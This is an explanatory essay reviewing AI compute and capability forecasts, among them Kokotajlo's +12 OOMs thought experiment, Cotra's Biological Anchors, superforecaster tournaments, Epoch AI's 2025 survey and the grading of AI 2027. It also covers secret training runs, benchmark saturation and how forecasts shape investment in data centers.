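In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked what would have happened if all computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and data transfer to match. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) A project that used 10²³ FLOP, about as much as GPT-3, could have used 10³⁵ instead. Kokotajlo described five things developers might have built, including a brain-sized model that plays thousands of games and a simulation of evolution on a virtual planet. He gave a 90 percent chance that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020. By "transformative" he meant changing the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

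Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Biological Anchors, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020's methods, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when a developer would have that much. Her best guess implied only about a 50 percent chance that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. Kokotajlo, who wanted to find the source of his disagreement with Cotra, calculated that raising that probability to 80 percent would move her median date from around 2050 to around 2040.

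In a review posted under *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a reader praised Kokotajlo for starting with an amount of compute and asking what people could build with it. Forecasters usually start with a particular technology and ask how much compute it needs, so they can miss easier ways to get the same result. But the reviewer complained that the five examples describe "inputs, not outcomes", because they show how developers could use the compute but leave readers to imagine the results. Kokotajlo replied that he could have made much the same point with a millionfold increase, but a thousandfold one would have been too small.

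A hundredfold increase is smaller still, and researchers can compare it with real cases because scaling laws and families of models cover increases of about that size. They can measure how much a fixed method gains from the extra compute, but they can't tell from this whether compute alone would eventually produce transformative AI. If a hundredfold increase from GPT-3 didn't produce it, someone who expected it to take 10³³ FLOP would have no reason to change their mind. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, which covers a little over three of the twelve factors of ten.

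Kokotajlo also told readers to ignore some side effects, such as people taking AI safety more seriously. That makes sense in a thought experiment about whether compute alone can be enough. But in a real hundredfold increase spread over several years, changes in prices, rivals' behavior and safety rules are a large part of the effect.

### Forecasts about compute and forecasts about its effects

One wrong input can spoil a good model's forecast, as happened with Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares her assumptions with later estimates from Epoch AI. She was close on how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200 percent. Over five years, her rate compounds to less than a fourfold improvement, and Epoch AI's to a 243-fold one.

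Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image-recognition models, in which the compute needed to match an old model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow test, but not on something nobody has built. This adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction, since frontier AI had more room for improvement than an old image test. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main ones.

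*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* found a similar gap in a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson. His model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 12-fold on Epoch AI's figures. A hundredfold increase takes about five years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one. According to Astral Codex Ten, Epoch AI's figures move the model's date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030, though nobody can check the 2030 date yet either.

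Others made their largest mistakes about compute itself. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about long-term risks. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Cotra's forecast for 2025 was $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a developer had spent more than $35 million on a run by 2023, and Bengio's team puts frontier runs in early 2026 at about $500 million.

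The superforecasters also expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected it to double every 2.5 years. With the superforecasters' inputs, her model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050, and the slower growth in spending is the biggest reason. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the exercise with another Epoch AI model. The superforecasters' 90 percent ranges for growth in spending and for algorithmic progress didn't overlap with Epoch AI's 80 percent ranges, so at least one side was too confident.

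Superforecasters and experts in a forecasting tournament underestimated what AI would be able to do. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Some of this error may have come from expecting too little compute, and some from underestimating what a given amount of compute would achieve. The tournament could have separated these two errors by also asking what AI would achieve if spending on training reached particular levels.

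Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. But many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, and extending trends works worst when the trend in compute changes.

### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected fast AI progress.

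| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

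Survey respondents were mostly close on benchmarks but predicted only about half the revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Many also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Forecasters can therefore predict capability accurately and still be far off on revenue, and so on how much compute developers can afford.

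The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast both compute and its effects. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Compute was mostly on pace. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85, but OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. For 2026, the scenario forecast revenue of $55 billion for the leading company, and Anthropic passed that in the third quarter.

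These grades depend on the grading method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and counting each prediction equally raises the average pace to 75 percent. The project found an error in the time-horizon graph it had published with the scenario. Progress was about a third slower than in that graph but on pace with a corrected version. The project was also grading its own forecast. It writes that most of its uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive comes from not knowing how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

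### Secret training runs

*AI 2027* describes new data centers that could train a model with a thousand times GPT-4's compute. The graders couldn't tell whether this scenario was right about the largest training run. Their best guess was that no leading company had done a run much larger than GPT-4.5's by early 2026, but they had "extremely wide uncertainty" because developers no longer publish compute figures.

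Secrecy makes it hard to learn from a wrong forecast. If a new model disappoints, outsiders can't tell whether a larger training run brought little improvement or never happened. Developers may also keep their most expensive models to themselves. According to Hadshar, Cotra expected unreleased runs to cost two to eight times as much as released ones. Whitfill and colleagues estimated even the total compute in their model by converting spending into FLOP, guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how efficiently it used them.

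Developers could remove much of this uncertainty without revealing their methods. If each published the total FLOP of its largest training run every year, after a delay of a year or two, outsiders could at least check whether capability had increased with compute.

### Benchmarks near their maximum

Near the top of a benchmark, a forecast can be close to the actual score and still be far off on ability. The survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only 7 points too high, but on the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference between 81 and 88 percent represents the same gap in ability as the difference between 50 and 63 percent.

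The highest achievable benchmark score may also be below 100 percent. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held SWE-bench scores down, because it thought only 5 to 10 percent of the questions were wrong. About a month later, in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59 percent of these problems, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct answers. Faulty tests may therefore explain some of the forecasters' apparent overestimate.

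When AI systems reach the maximum score on a benchmark, replacing it breaks the record that forecasters need for long-term comparisons. Indexes that combine benchmarks reduce this problem, but their methods change too. For example, Epoch AI switched its Capabilities Index to a new statistical model in November 2026.

### Forecasts that affect investment

A forecast about AI can change how much compute developers have, because developers and investors use scaling laws to guide major investments, as Bengio's team notes. However, scaling laws predict a model's error rather than its usefulness, which is what customers pay for. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI still withdrew it.

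If investors believe an optimistic forecast, they finance more data centers, which makes the forecast's predictions about compute more likely to come true. If they stop believing it, they can cause the slowdown they fear. Bengio's team describes four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, that it considers plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A sharp drop in investment is one possible cause of a stall. If developers or governments slow down in response to a forecast of danger, they can prevent the danger, and people may later count the forecast as a mistake.

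Developers, including Anthropic, order compute long before they know what customers will want. A forecast of rapid growth can therefore look accurate for a year or two because people relied on it when they financed new data centers. It becomes clear whether the predicted customers exist only once the chips are running and the payments are due.
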